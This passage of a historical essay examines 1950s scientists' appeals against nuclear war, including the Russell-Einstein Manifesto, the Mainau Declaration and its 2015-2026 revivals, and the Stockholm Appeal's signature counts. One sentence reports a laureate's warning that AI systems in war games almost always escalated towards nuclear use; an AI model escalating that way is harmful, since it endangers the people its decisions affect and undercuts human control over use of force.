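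From then on nobody could change the wording without losing Einstein's signature, the most famous on it. Joliot-Curie accepted this when he met Russell in Paris, though he later tried to have the text changed. Scientists who had not yet replied could only sign the same text or decline. This spared Russell a long negotiation among men who disagreed about the Cold War, but it also meant he could not revise a sentence to win over someone who objected to it.

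### The argument

Russell and Einstein (1955), in *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, made their case in little more than a thousand words. Without the rhetoric, it runs like this:

1. In any future world war, the combatants will use nuclear weapons.
2. A war with hydrogen bombs might put an end to the human race.
3. An agreement to ban the bombs would not prevent this, because both sides would start making them as soon as war broke out.
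4. A world war therefore cannot serve any government's purposes, and governments must settle all their disputes by peaceful means.

The Russell–Einstein Manifesto states its first premise in the closing resolution, that nuclear weapons will "certainly" be used in any future world war. Slessor, who had first-hand knowledge of British nuclear planning, also thought that another world war would be fought with hydrogen bombs. But Russell and Einstein had been wrong about something similar. In 1930 both signed a manifesto warning that a new war would annihilate much of the population "by fire, poison gas and chemicals". In 1936 Russell still expected bombers to destroy civilised life in Europe within days of an outbreak, but by 1941 he had admitted exaggerating. Britain and Germany both had poison gas throughout the Second World War, and neither dropped it on the other's cities. Evidently, two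 sides that fear retaliation can both refrain from using a weapon, even in a war for survival. The first premise was a reasonable forecast, especially for a side facing defeat, but "certainly" was too strong.

Russell relied on experts for the second premise. He wrote that none of them would say the worst was certain, but none could rule it out, and those who knew most were the gloomiest. He added that their views did not seem to depend on their politics. Readers had to take his word for this, since he had removed the quotations, and Adrian, whom he had quoted on the air, refused to sign. Russell called this refusal his most personal disappointment in the whole business. Few of the signatories had worked on the effects of radiation. The exceptions were Joseph Rotblat, who had worked out how the Bikini bomb produced so much fallout, and the American geneticist Hermann Muller, who had shown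 that X-rays cause mutations.

Even if the danger was real, the argument depends on how likely it was. The National WWII Museum's *Standing against "Universal Death"* describes the reasoning as an argument from the worst case, that mankind must give up war because any war might end in annihilation. A government that put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could still prefer war to conquest, while one that put it at one in three would find that much harder to justify. The manifesto contains no estimate, and in 1955 nobody could have supplied a good one. Its premise was strong enough to show that a world war would be a reckless gamble, but not that every government must prefer any peaceful outcome to such a war.

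The third premise set Russell against the communist peace movement, which wanted a ban on the bomb before anything else. He reasoned that once war has begun, if only one side makes hydrogen bombs, that side will win and the other will lose. Each side will therefore make them whatever the other does, and both will end up worse off than if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

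But a promise not to go to war looks no safer than a promise not to make bombs. A government willing to break one treaty to avoid defeat might break another to seize an advantage. Russell's answer, which he had published many times, was a world government with a monopoly of the major weapons. The manifesto only hints at this when it says that abolishing war will require "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty". Some readers on each side would have refused to sign anything more explicit. Without that proposal, however, the manifesto gives governments a reason to want peace but no way to hold one another to it.

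Russell also added a paragraph welcoming a nuclear ban, within a general reduction of armaments, as a first step that would reduce tension and make both sides less afraid of a surprise attack. He admitted to Muller that he had put this in "to conciliate Communist opinion". He was less generous in private, writing in a typescript of December 1955 that a ban would be a large military gain for the Soviet Union, which had more soldiers than the West and was closer to Western Europe. The paragraph does contain a safeguard, since the fear of a surprise attack would lessen only "if each side believed that the other had carried it out sincerely". Western governments would have said that this was why they insisted on inspection.

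Many people accepted the first two premises and drew the opposite conclusion. If a hydrogen bomb war would ruin both sides, then neither would dare to start one, and the bombs would keep the peace. Two of the men Russell quoted in "Man's Peril" believed this theory, known as deterrence. He quoted them accurately about the danger but left out the conclusion they drew from it. Slessor, appearing on television with Russell in April 1954, called the weapons "a reason for real hope and encouragement". Joubert thought that the hydrogen bomb might bring peace at once and possibly for ever.

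The manifesto does not reply to them directly. It could have answered that a threat may work for years and still fail once, through panic or miscalculation, and its passage on surprise attack comes close to this when it describes both sides as living in "nervous apprehension". Russell was not consistent. On BBC radio in February 1955 he showed less confidence in deterrence than the other two guests. In the typescript of that December, written after a conference of foreign ministers had failed, he said that the world owed the preservation of peace to nuclear weapons on both sides. One can hold that view and still want to abolish war, since a peace that depends on fear may not last. But the view gives a government good reason to keep its bombs while it looks for something better.

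### A public acknowledgement

The manifesto ends with a draft resolution, which the signatories invited the proposed conference, other scientists and the general public to adopt. It urges governments "to realize, and to acknowledge publicly", that a world war cannot further their purposes, and to settle their disputes peacefully. The manifesto was therefore an appeal, not a pledge. Realizing and publicly acknowledging are separate requests, and a cabinet that had read the evidence on fallout and quietly concluded that war was madness would have met only the first.

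Russell pressed the second in his covering letter to heads of state, which he issued with the text and a press release as *A statement on nuclear weapons* (1955). He hoped the leaders would give "public expression" to their opinion, and did not ask them to tell him what they thought or to study the matter. That fits his story of the duellists. If each side already suspected that a war would be suicidal, a private answer to Russell would change nothing between them, whereas a public one would be visible to the other side and to its own citizens.

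Russell had warned in the broadcast, though, that a government that announced it would never go to war would be at the mercy of its rival. The resolution called for an easier statement, that a world war would benefit nobody. A leader could make it while keeping all his bombs and threatening to use them if attacked, so it would have shown little about how he would behave in a crisis.

The letter was in one respect worse designed than the plan for neutral mediation. Under that plan, neutrals would propose terms that both sides could accept at the same moment. Russell wrote to each head of state separately and did not offer to hold back the first reply until the others had arrived, so someone still had to go first. The leaders of four of the governments were due to meet in Geneva on 18 July, nine days after the manifesto appeared, and could at least have spoken together there.

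### Choosing the signatories

Russell preferred Nobel laureates, but according to Rotblat he cared more about political balance. Einstein had approved a list of fifteen names besides their own:

- from Western Europe and the United States, Lord Adrian, Niels Bohr, Max Born, the British cancer researcher Alexander Haddow, Otto Hahn, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, Wolfgang Pauli, Cecil Powell, Manne Siegbahn and Harold Urey;
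- from communist countries, the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld, the Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn and the Chinese geologist Li Sze Kuang;
- from elsewhere in Asia, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha and the Japanese physicist Hideki Yukawa.

Only three of the fifteen lived under communist governments, so balance did not mean equal numbers. Because few laureates lived in communist or developing countries, Russell relaxed the laureate requirement to invite scientists from Moscow, Beijing and Bombay.

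Russell let the people he invited see the names of the others, so each could consider who else might sign as well as the argument. The Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 55769* (1996), a catalogue entry for his letter to Bohr of 5 April, shows that he enclosed a list of "suggested signatories" with the draft. The Archives' entries for his letters to Urey and Born record the same enclosure. Another entry notes that Bohr wrote to Born on 20 April about whether to sign. According to McMaster University's *Einstein's Approval of the Manifesto*, Russell had sought Einstein's signature first because he realised that others would more readily follow Einstein.

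The list also put people off. Urey, an American chemist who had worked on the wartime bomb project, told Russell that he disliked some of the people on it. He objected to communists from democratic countries, but not to those from communist ones. Siegbahn, a Swedish physicist, hesitated because "the eastern side" had used peace resolutions and peace conferences as propaganda. Hahn feared for the appeal that he and Born were planning. In the reasons that Bone quotes, these three objected to the other people involved or to how others would see the association, and none disputed the danger. A better account of fallout would therefore not have changed their minds.

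Skobeltsyn, Li and Bhabha did not sign either. Rotblat says only that they had various reasons. Russell deeply regretted their absence, and it was the largest gap in the list, since it left the document with no signature from the Soviet Union, China or India, the leading neutral country. Skobeltsyn, at least, probably did not decline because of a firm objection to the project. In November 1955 Burhop reported that Skobeltsyn and three other Soviet academicians would probably help launch the scientists' conference.

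Ten of the fifteen did not sign. The five who did were Born, Infeld, Joliot-Curie, Powell and Yukawa. Russell added Rotblat and three Americans (Muller, Linus Pauling and Percy Bridgman). With Einstein and Russell himself, there were eleven signatories.

| Signatory | Country | Nobel Prize by July 1955 | Place in the political balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | United States | Physics, 1921 | Thought agreement with Moscow possible; opposed McCarthyism |
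| Bertrand Russell | Britain | Literature, 1950 | Critic of the Soviet regime since 1920 |
| Max Born | West Germany | Physics, 1954 | Uneasy about signing with Western communists |
| Percy Bridgman | United States | Physics, 1946 | A Western name added after the first invitations |
| Leopold Infeld | Poland | None | The only signatory from a communist country |
| Frédéric Joliot-Curie | France | Chemistry, 1935 | Communist Party member; president of the World Peace Council |
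| Hermann Muller | United States | Physiology or medicine, 1946 | Took the Western view that arms reductions must be balanced |
| Linus Pauling | United States | Chemistry, 1954 | Willing to work with communists against the arms race |
| Cecil Powell | Britain | Physics, 1950 | On the left; Born believed him widely known as a communist |
| Joseph Rotblat | Britain | None | Had left the American bomb project in 1944 |
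| Hideki Yukawa | Japan | Physics, 1949 | From the country of the *Lucky Dragon*'s crew |

Blitz calls the manifesto the first joint declaration by communist and non-communist scientists against nuclear and world war. The signatories' politics varied, but mostly from left to right within the West. Ten of the eleven lived in the United States or in countries allied with it. A Western scientist who would sign only beside Soviet colleagues had no reason to join, and an official in Washington could not learn from the list what scientists in Moscow would support. The list was better evidence of opinion within the West. Russell, a longtime anti-communist, signed alongside the president of the World Peace Council, who accepted a text that called hopes for a simple ban on the bomb an illusion.

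### Reservations in print

Joliot-Curie nearly withdrew. Shortly before the launch he wrote that he feared he could not sign after all, and he was too ill to travel to London to discuss it. On the last evening he sent Pierre Biquard, a colleague from the World Federation, who arrived with Burhop at half past eleven. Russell later told Rotblat that Burhop was "the bluest of Tories" compared with Biquard.

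They could not change the text Einstein had signed, and it was too late to consult the others. As Russell recalled in *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell* (1969), he offered to put Joliot-Curie's objections in footnotes and to read them out the next morning. He had already handled an objection from one of the Americans, Muller, in the same way. Some time after midnight, Biquard agreed and signed on Joliot-Curie's behalf.

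The three short notes all concern issues that divided the blocs. The Manifesto asks whether mankind will renounce war, and Joliot-Curie added "as a means of settling differences between States", which left room for revolutions and for armed revolts by colonial peoples. He also added to the passage on limiting national sovereignty that everyone must agree to the limits and that they must be in everyone's interests, which would rule out a world authority imposed by a Western majority. Muller noted that he took "a general reduction of armaments", in the paragraph on disarmament, to mean a simultaneous and balanced reduction of all armaments. The Soviet Union had proposed that the great powers each cut their forces by about a third. The Western powers wanted balanced cuts because the Soviet proposal would have preserved the Soviet advantage in manpower.

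The footnotes made the signatories look less unanimous, but they allowed Russell to keep both a committed communist and an American who distrusted Soviet disarmament proposals on the document. Readers could see how much the two agreed on, where they disagreed, and that neither had been tricked into endorsing the other's policy.

### Caxton Hall

Russell invited reporters to a press conference "of world significance" on Saturday 9 July without telling them what it was about. Pugwash's *Audio*, a page with a recording of the event, reports that he feared a "damp squib". The organisers booked a small room at Caxton Hall in Westminster, then a larger one, and finally the largest in the building. Press, radio and television correspondents from many countries filled it.

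Russell asked Rotblat to chair the press conference because he expected technical questions about the hydrogen bomb, and Rotblat was the only signatory who had worked on the Manhattan Project. Rotblat was spending the week before the conference with friends in Bray, an Irish village, and Russell reached him through the police station, which had the only telephone.

Russell read the manifesto aloud and took questions, which Rotblat thought he handled with wit. He told the reporters that none of the replies he had received from scientists had been unsympathetic, although Hahn and Siegbahn had already written to explain why they would not join him. According to the press release, some of the scientists he had approached had not yet replied.

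Russell also mistakenly left Born off the list he released that day, which had only ten names. Born was one of the two men whose letters had prompted the project. Blitz puts the omission down to haste. Bone suggests that Born had hedged his acceptance with so many doubts about appearing beside Joliot-Curie and Powell that Russell took it for a refusal.

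## The Mainau Declaration: an appeal by Nobel laureates only

Eighteen Nobel laureates issued the Mainau Declaration on 15 July 1955. Born, whose name Russell had left off his list six days earlier, helped to write the declaration and signed it. Its chief organiser was Otto Hahn, who had discovered nuclear fission with Fritz Strassmann in 1938 and was now president of the Max Planck Society, West Germany's leading organisation for basic research. In *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, the historian of science Horst Kant (2002) traced the declaration's history through Hahn's letters, diary and notebook. They show that Hahn agreed with Russell about the danger but took considerable trouble to avoid signing beside some of the people Russell had invited.

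### Hahn changes his mind

In November 1953 Hahn told a correspondent that protests and appeals were evidently useless. He wrote that neither the Americans nor the Russians wanted war, and that politics was evidently stronger than any appeal. In August 1945, when the British were holding him with other German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, he had thanked God "on my bended knees" that the Germans had not made an atomic bomb. But he saw no point in speaking out against the bomb publicly, and many of his German colleagues agreed.

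By January 1955 Hahn had decided to write an article because, he noted in his diary, people kept writing to ask him "why is science silent?" about the danger of nuclear war. Kant warns that Hahn often wrote up his diary later, but Hahn told Born in a letter of 5 February that he had drafted the article about ten days earlier, which supports the entry. He may also have become more frightened, since the Bikini test had taken place after his letter of 1953.

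The Paris treaties of October 1954 were also about to bring West Germany into NATO and give it an army, and the international protest movement had finally reached the German public.

Born wrote to Hahn on 1 February proposing that leading scientists, perhaps all of them Nobel laureates, publish a warning. He expected the objection that politicians would ignore it. Hahn shared Born's concern but thought the other German laureates might be afraid of meddling in politics. Hahn was afraid of this too and did not want to stand out from the rest.

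A political quarrel put Hahn on the air anyway. Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, had asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg to postpone a radio talk on atomic energy until the Paris treaties were settled. Hinrich Kopf, the Social Democratic premier of Lower Saxony, suspected Adenauer of hiding the danger from the public because it might turn them against rearmament. Kopf visited Hahn at home and asked whether German scientists were still free to say what they thought. Hahn guessed that Heisenberg's talk was only about a planned reactor, and offered Kopf his own article as proof that scientists could discuss the bomb. On 8 February the regional broadcaster telephoned to ask for a recording, then postponed another professor's lecture to make room.

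Hahn's talk on 13 February was about cobalt-60, a radioactive form of cobalt that doctors use to treat cancer. Ordinary cobalt turns into cobalt-60 when it absorbs neutrons, so a hydrogen bomb in a cobalt casing would produce even more dangerous fallout. Hahn warned that a power-obsessed dictator might use such a weapon to destroy the civilised world along with his own country. He also said that in a war with such bombs "there are no longer victors and vanquished" (as translated in the Max Planck Society's *Science's appeal against war*). He added that a united appeal by all responsible scientists ought to be able to bring the leaders of both blocs to the negotiating table.

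The physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had worried that the talk would cause panic. Born heard it and wrote the same evening that the united appeal should really happen, as a "mass attack" by many leading physicists, chemists and physiologists. Hahn received many letters in the following weeks. He noticed that the response was strongest on the left, and that Otto Grotewohl, the East German prime minister, had cited the talk in one of his peace appeals.

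German nuclear scientists also had a professional interest in condemning the bomb. The Allies had banned most applied nuclear research in Germany after the war, and reactor work remained banned until 1955. Hahn, Heisenberg and Weizsäcker had been trying for years to loosen the restrictions. According to Kant, the scientists realised that it would help their plans to show that they were interested only in peaceful research. He does not quote any of them saying so, but it fits the end of Hahn's broadcast, which assured listeners that Germany had no intention of building atomic bombs and wished to share in the peaceful uses of fission. A reader who knew this had some reason to discount Hahn's and Heisenberg's signatures as evidence of the danger, but not those of an American biochemist or a Swiss chemist, who had nothing to gain from a German reactor.

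### A list without Joliot-Curie

Hahn refused to join either Russell or Joliot-Curie's World Federation of Scientific Workers because he feared being associated with communists, which was damaging in West Germany. He found another sponsor in the meeting of Nobel laureates held every summer since 1951 at Lindau, on Lake Constance. He already sat on its organising committee. The meeting's patron, the Swedish count Lennart Bernadotte, liked the plan and suggested issuing the appeal from his island, Mainau.

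Only laureates in the sciences could be first signatories. Hahn hoped that this would give the appeal more political weight and protect it from communist influence. The rule would not have excluded Joliot-Curie and Powell, who also had Nobel Prizes, so Hahn left them off the list of people to approach. Russell had kept Joliot-Curie as a signatory of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto by printing his objections in footnotes. Hahn wanted a list of signatories that a cautious Western scientist could join without first having to ask about the others.

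The rule also excluded the Soviet Union, because no living Soviet scientist had a Nobel Prize in July 1955. The chemist Nikolai Semyonov became the first to win one the following year. The Lindau meetings themselves were open to the East. According to Burmester (2015), in *Wissenschaft aus erster Hand*, East German lecturers and students came regularly in the mid-1950s, but Soviet laureates did not attend until 1968.

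Kant reports that Hahn also held back invitations to some German laureates so that German names would not predominate. He only partly succeeded. Kant lists eight of the eighteen first signatories under Germany, four under the United States, two each under Sweden and Switzerland, and one each under Britain and Japan. Gustav Hertz, a physicist in Leipzig whose signature would have added a name from a communist country, did not sign until November.

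Too many German names might have invited questions about the war. Hahn and Heisenberg had both worked on the German uranium project. Burmester's book includes a memoir by Beate Hein Bennett, whose father helped found the meetings. She remembers an afternoon in 1962 when the biochemist Adolf Butenandt, another of the eighteen signatories, remarked that scientists who had stayed in Germany were suspect from the start. Born, whom the Nazis had driven out, said nothing. Such questions continue, and in July 2026 the organisers announced that they would commission research into the biographies of some early participants. Their statement discusses Hans von Euler-Chelpin, one of the signatories from Sweden (Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Statement History LNLM Founding* (2026)).

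### A text nobody could amend

Born wrote the first draft. Hahn thought parts of a version by Heisenberg went too far, and one by an official of the Max Planck Society was perhaps too popular in style. Hahn preferred Weizsäcker's suggestions, and Weizsäcker wrote the final text after discussing it with the other three. Weizsäcker could not sign it because he had no Nobel Prize. He was moving from physics to philosophy and asked Hahn never to mention his role, because he would otherwise have no peace for his work.

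The German organisers deliberately settled the wording of their declaration in advance, whereas the wording of Russell's manifesto had been fixed by chance, through Einstein's death. In May Weizsäcker told Born that he and Hahn wanted no great debate at Lindau. The laureates could discuss the text, but the organisers had to be determined to publish more or less the version they brought, because in his experience large groups could not produce a carefully considered text.

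They also worked in private. Born told Hahn in April that he would sign Russell's statement as well, since Russell and Einstein would resent a refusal. He saw little harm in letting Russell read the German text, as long as Russell did not show it to Powell, the communist physicist J. D. Bernal or others in his group.

The letters that Kant quotes show that the text existed before the laureates arrived. Google Arts & Culture instead says that the laureates drafted the appeal together. In its account, a visit to Lindau in 1954 by Albert Schweitzer, the doctor and Nobel peace laureate, inspired Heisenberg, who had all the laureates in nuclear research invited the next year. But most of the signatories were not nuclear scientists. The 1955 meeting was mainly for chemists, and ten of the eighteen signatories had won the chemistry prize. A few of them knew radioactivity well, including Hahn, Frederick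 Soddy and George de Hevesy, but Paul Müller had won his prize for discovering that DDT kills insects. The list was therefore better evidence that eminent scientists were willing to speak than that experts had examined the fallout.

### Refusals and a late consent

Born reported on 21 April that Yukawa had accepted "enthusiastically". Niels Bohr and the Finnish biochemist Artturi Virtanen declined. Born relayed Bohr's refusal on 25 April, five days after Bohr had written to him about Russell's manifesto, so Bohr may have turned down both statements at once.

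Weizsäcker was not troubled by refusals made for respectable reasons, but he was more worried that the appeal would come too late, after several similar ones, to make much impression. The delay would hardly matter to a reader who wanted to know which scientists were willing to take part, because each new list could include different people. But editors might well treat a second warning as old news, and the declaration attracted little public response.

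Russell's manifesto appeared two days before the Lindau meeting opened. On 12 July Hahn wrote in his notebook that its content was roughly the same as that of his own declaration, but that he had refused to sign it because of its one-sided left-wing tendency.

On 11 July Hahn spent part of the afternoon in long discussions with the sixteen laureates who had come to Lindau. "Finally Lipmann gives in too," he noted, referring to Fritz Lipmann, a biochemist from Boston. Hahn did not note Lipmann's objection. Lipmann may have found an answer to it, or he may not have wanted to be the only person in the room who refused. Either way, the sixteen could see where the others stood, while the scientists who received Russell's letters had only a list of people who might sign.

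### Counting the signatures

The Max Planck Society's archive holds the typed original and copies, and the catalogue entry, Archivportal-D's *Mainauer Kundgebung (Mainau Statement)*, lists sixteen signatures. The usual figure of eighteen also counts Yukawa and the American physicist Arthur Compton, who supported the declaration but were not at Lindau. The total a year later is less certain. Kant gives 51 signatures, but his own footnote lists 52 names, and the Lindau organisers also use 52. The total may be higher still, because Kant writes that all ten speakers announced for the 1956 meeting had signed, and two of them, John Cockcroft and Patrick Blackett, are not among the 52.

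Born, Muller and Yukawa signed both 1955 texts at launch, though few people in Germany would have known this about Born. Russell had told the press that Born "had refused to sign". On 31 July he sent Born a copy of a public apology, which the Bertrand Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 58931* (1995) describes, but most German publications continued to omit Born.

By 1956 every living Nobel laureate who had signed Russell's manifesto had also signed Hahn's declaration, including Joliot-Curie, Powell and Russell himself. Russell and another signatory, the Finnish novelist Frans Sillanpää, had won their prizes for literature, so the organisers had evidently relaxed the rule about science. Hahn even tried to bring Joliot-Curie to the 1956 meeting. Apparently a communist's signature no longer endangered the declaration once it had appeared under names that nobody could call communist.

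Six of the ten people on Russell's original list who did not sign his manifesto were Nobel laureates. Four of those six, Hahn, Lord Adrian, Wolfgang Pauli and Harold Urey, signed the Mainau Declaration. Urey had objected to the Western communists on Russell's list, yet his name appears with Joliot-Curie's on the Declaration. He may have signed before Joliot-Curie did, or he may have minded less because Hahn was the sponsor. The other signatories cannot fully explain why these four signed one appeal and not the other, because the texts differed and relations between the blocs improved after the Geneva summit of July 1955. But the four probably found the case against nuclear war convincing before they read Weizsäcker's version of it.

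### Deterrence in the two texts

Unlike Russell and Einstein, the Mainau signatories directly answered the claim that fear of the hydrogen bomb was keeping the peace. They did not deny that peace was perhaps being preserved "precisely by the fear of these weapons". But they called it a delusion to think that governments could avoid war this way for long, since "fear and tension have often engendered wars". Someone who believed in deterrence could accept the first point and still be alarmed by the second. Weizsäcker repeated the concession in the Göttingen Declaration of 1957, of which he was also the main author. Its passage on deterrence begins with "We do not deny", in the translation published by the University of Göttingen.

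The signatories also called it a delusion that countries could go on fighting small wars with ordinary weapons, because a nation in extreme danger would use any weapon that science could provide. This claim is narrower than the manifesto's "certainly", because it applies only when one side is desperate. But even the narrower claim has an exception, since Germany did not drop poison gas on British cities when it faced total defeat in 1945.

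The Mainau Declaration ends with a stronger claim than its argument supports. The signatories first described what might happen, asking who could guarantee that a war between great powers would not become deadly and warning that it could annihilate "whole peoples", including neutrals. They then declared that all nations must renounce force even as a last resort, and that otherwise "they will cease to exist".

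The laureates' demand was also harder to act on than Russell's, because the Mainau text has no first step that one government could take and another could observe, like the public acknowledgement Russell had requested. According to the Bertrand Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 7469* (2014), Russell told Rotblat in January 1956 that the Mainau organisers Born and Hahn both opposed an international conference.

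### The form revived

Laureates at Lindau have used the form again three times, though the 2026 appeal did not involve a new signed declaration.

| Year | Subject | Names at launch | Later total | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Nuclear war | 18 | 52 | All nations should renounce force as a last resort |
| 2015 | Climate change | 36 | 76 | Nations meeting in Paris should limit future emissions |
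| 2024 | Nuclear weapons | 30 | 104 | All nations should ensure that nobody uses nuclear weapons again |
| 2026 | Nuclear weapons | 3 speakers | 129 supporters of the recommendations | Governments should take four specific steps |

The astronomer Brian Schmidt initiated the 2015 declaration, and the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings presented it to policymakers around the time of the Paris climate conference. Its signatories wrote that they were not speaking as experts on climate change, and they relied on the latest report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses the research. They also expressed respect for the scientific process behind the report. Their 76 signatures therefore add little independent evidence about the climate, but they show that eminent scientists in other fields trusted climate researchers.

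Schmidt and the physicist David Gross initiated the 2024 text. They borrowed the original's description of the signatories as scientists of "different countries, different creeds, and different political persuasions". In 1955 those words introduced a list from which Hahn had deliberately excluded two left-wing laureates. The Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Mainau Declaration 2024 on Nuclear Weapons* (2024) reports that all the laureates present endorsed the new text and that more than 600 alumni of the meetings later added their names. The new text omits the passage on deterrence, the most carefully argued part of the original. It also wrongly states that the number of countries with nuclear weapons had grown tenfold since 1955, when it had grown from three to nine.

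On 1 July 2026 Gross, Schmidt and the chemist W. E. Moerner returned to the subject at the 75th Lindau meeting. Gross put the chance of nuclear war at about two per cent a year, and concluded that "the half-life of civilization is 34 years". The arithmetic is right, since a 98 per cent chance of avoiding war each year gives about a 50 per cent chance of avoiding it for 34 years. At one per cent, his figure for the end of the twentieth century, the half-life would be 69 years. This makes the 1955 argument more precise, because deterrence can be very likely to work in any one year and still probably fail within a lifetime. But the two per cent is Gross's own estimate, and the phrase "half-life of civilization" assumes that any nuclear war would end civilisation.

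The three speakers presented recommendations from the Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which met in July 2025. According to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' summary, all states should reaffirm the moratorium on nuclear tests and advance ratification of the treaty banning them. Russia and the United States should immediately begin negotiating a successor to New START, their expired arms treaty, and future talks should include China. Humans must also keep meaningful control over every decision to use nuclear weapons. Moerner said that at least two people should take part in each decision, and warned that AI systems in war games had almost always escalated towards nuclear use.

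Gross thought that young physicists knew too little about nuclear weapons, and urged the 600 at the meeting to inform themselves and then their friends and colleagues. Schmidt did not think leaders needed convincing of the danger, since none of them, he said, called nuclear war a good thing. Accordingly, three of the four recommendations concern steps by each country that other governments could observe, such as ratifying a treaty or opening talks.

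## Numbers, political balance and personal pledges in three other appeals

The few famous people who signed the 1955 statements asked governments to act but made no personal commitments. Other organisers in the same decade took different approaches. In 1950 the communist peace movement relied on numbers and claimed half a billion signatures against the bomb. In 1957 eighteen West German nuclear scientists promised to refuse a particular kind of work, while the American chemist Linus Pauling began collecting scientists' signatures for a single measure, an end to nuclear tests. Outsiders could learn different things from a signature depending on how much the signer risked by giving it and would have risked by refusing.

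### The Stockholm Appeal: half a billion names

On 19 March 1950 the forerunner of the World Peace Council, a committee led by Frédéric Joliot-Curie, adopted a three-sentence appeal in Stockholm. The committee demanded an unconditional ban on atomic weapons under strict international control, declared that it would regard the first government to use them as a war criminal, and called on people of good will everywhere to sign.

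The historian Elisabeth Forster (2018), in *Bellicose peace*, cites the total that the Council announced that November: 500,049,217 signatures, 225 million of them from China. Joliot-Curie had published an earlier count in August, when the total stood at 273 million and about 86 per cent of the names came from countries under communist rule. Some of his figures were:

| Country | Population (millions) | Claimed signatures (millions) | Share of population |
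|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany | 18.5 | 17.0 | 92% |
| Poland | 24.5 | 18.0 | 73% |
| Soviet Union | 193 | 115.3 | 60% |
| Italy | 46 | 14.6 | 32% |
| France | 41.2 | 12.0 | 29% |
| China | 463 | 44.0 | 10% |
| West Germany | 49.7 | 2.0 | 4% |
| Britain | 50.5 | 0.8 | 2% |
| United States | 150 | 1.35 | 1% |

By November, China alone accounted for 45 per cent of the world total. Adding the August figures for the Soviet Union, Poland and East Germany brings the share to three-quarters, without counting any other communist state.

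The East German figure, 92 per cent of a population that includes infants, is too high to measure opinion. In Poland, members of local peace committees called at every flat and farmhouse in twos and threes to explain the "fight for peace" and ask for a signature. They had signatures from almost the whole adult population within two months, according to the Institute of National Remembrance's *Warsaw event of the communists of the world*. Poles lost nothing by signing, but to refuse they had to tell representatives of a one-party state, at their own door, that they would not sign for peace.

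The Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee asked for 30 million signatures in May and raised the target to 200 million in August, with a quota for each region. In September, with fewer than 119 million reported, it stopped insisting that officials collect signatures conscientiously and told every locality to make up the shortfall in October. Forster found no safeguard against signing twice or reporting false totals, and the *People's Daily* accepted postal signatures given by proxies for illiterate workers and peasants. East Germany's own peace committee complained of a "hunt for numbers records".

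Yet many who signed did fear the bomb. In one Shanghai district, officials who collected 6,003 signatures also recorded people's comments. Some approved of the campaign because they feared an atomic attack or a third world war. One person said that signing could not stop the bomb. Others rejected the campaign's politics. The Central Committee had instructed its propagandists to oppose only "aggressive war", a term that excluded China's own plans to take Taiwan and Tibet, but one resident said, "We oppose any war." The signatures did not show these differences. Kuran's theory that people under pressure misstate their opinions is usually used to explain hidden dissent, but here the pressure to sign also made it impossible to tell sincere support from obedience.

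Western governments could therefore easily dismiss the total because the Soviet government stood behind it. In *Conspiracy of peace*, Dobrenko (2016) argues that Moscow built the peace movement chiefly to serve its foreign policy, and describes how the Soviet Peace Committee depended on the party and the state. The organisers did little to attract people who might have balanced the list. Even a sympathetic account, the Marx Memorial Library's *The Threat of Nuclear War and the Stockholm Appeal*, records that the Council's opening congress rejected both pacifism and the non-aligned peace movement. On 22 June 1950 the American Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, called the campaign a "Trojan dove" in a speech that a New Zealand newspaper reported under the headline *Soviet "Peace" Talk Is "Trojan Dove"*. Three days later North Korea invaded the South with Soviet support, and in October China,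 the largest source of signatures, entered the war.

They also objected to the text. It included international control, which the West wanted, but the clause about war criminals applied only to the government that used the bomb first. Washington relied on its bombs to offset the larger Soviet army, so a promise never to strike first would have weakened its position much more than Moscow's, whoever had proposed it.

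In private, American officials were less confident that other governments would dismiss the Appeal. In September the acting Secretary of State, James Webb (1950), warned the American mission at the United Nations that the Soviet Union might submit a more balanced version. He thought many delegations might find it difficult to reject outright and might work out an "acceptable modification" instead. The State Department had tried to draft a counter-proposal but had not yet produced a suitable text. Webb was concerned about how delegations would vote in public on a text against atomic weapons, and he did not suggest that half a billion signatures had persuaded any of them. His warning suggests that governments can find a petition embarrassing to oppose even when they do not believe the count.

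The signatures from outside the communist countries deserve more attention than the total. *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s* notes that more than a million people signed in Britain, where the Communist Party was weak, and that support in France and Italy was much larger. These people signed voluntarily, though association with the campaign could be risky. The American historian W. E. B. Du Bois chaired a New York centre that distributed the petition, and in 1951 the government tried him as an unregistered foreign agent, but the judge acquitted him. The signatures were some evidence of how many Westerners would join a communist-led campaign against the bomb, but little evidence about the many others who feared the bomb and refused to support a campaign led by communists.

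In April 1950 Joliot-Curie told a French Communist congress that progressive scientists would never give any of their science for a war against the Soviet Union. In response, the government dismissed him as head of its atomic energy commission later that month. Unlike the Stockholm Appeal, his statement was a personal pledge, but it ruled out helping only one side.

### The Göttingen Declaration: eighteen refusals

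The West German physicists who made a more general promise in 1957 had first tried a private letter. By autumn 1956, newspapers were suggesting that the government wanted nuclear weapons for its new army. On 19 November, fourteen scientists, among them Otto Hahn, Werner Heisenberg and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, wrote to the defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss. In the passage that Kant quotes, they told him that the idea deeply disturbed them all because they had thought the government's renunciation of atomic weapons was final. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer had promised in 1954 that West Germany would not make such weapons on its territory, but he had not promised to refuse weapons made elsewhere.

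The scientists met Strauss in January 1957 and agreed to keep their misgivings out of the press for the moment. On 5 April, Adenauer told reporters that tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller ones meant for the battlefield, were basically a further development of artillery, and that German troops could not do without them. The physicist Walther Gerlach noticed the remarks the next day and told Weizsäcker, who consulted Hahn and Heisenberg and drafted a public reply.

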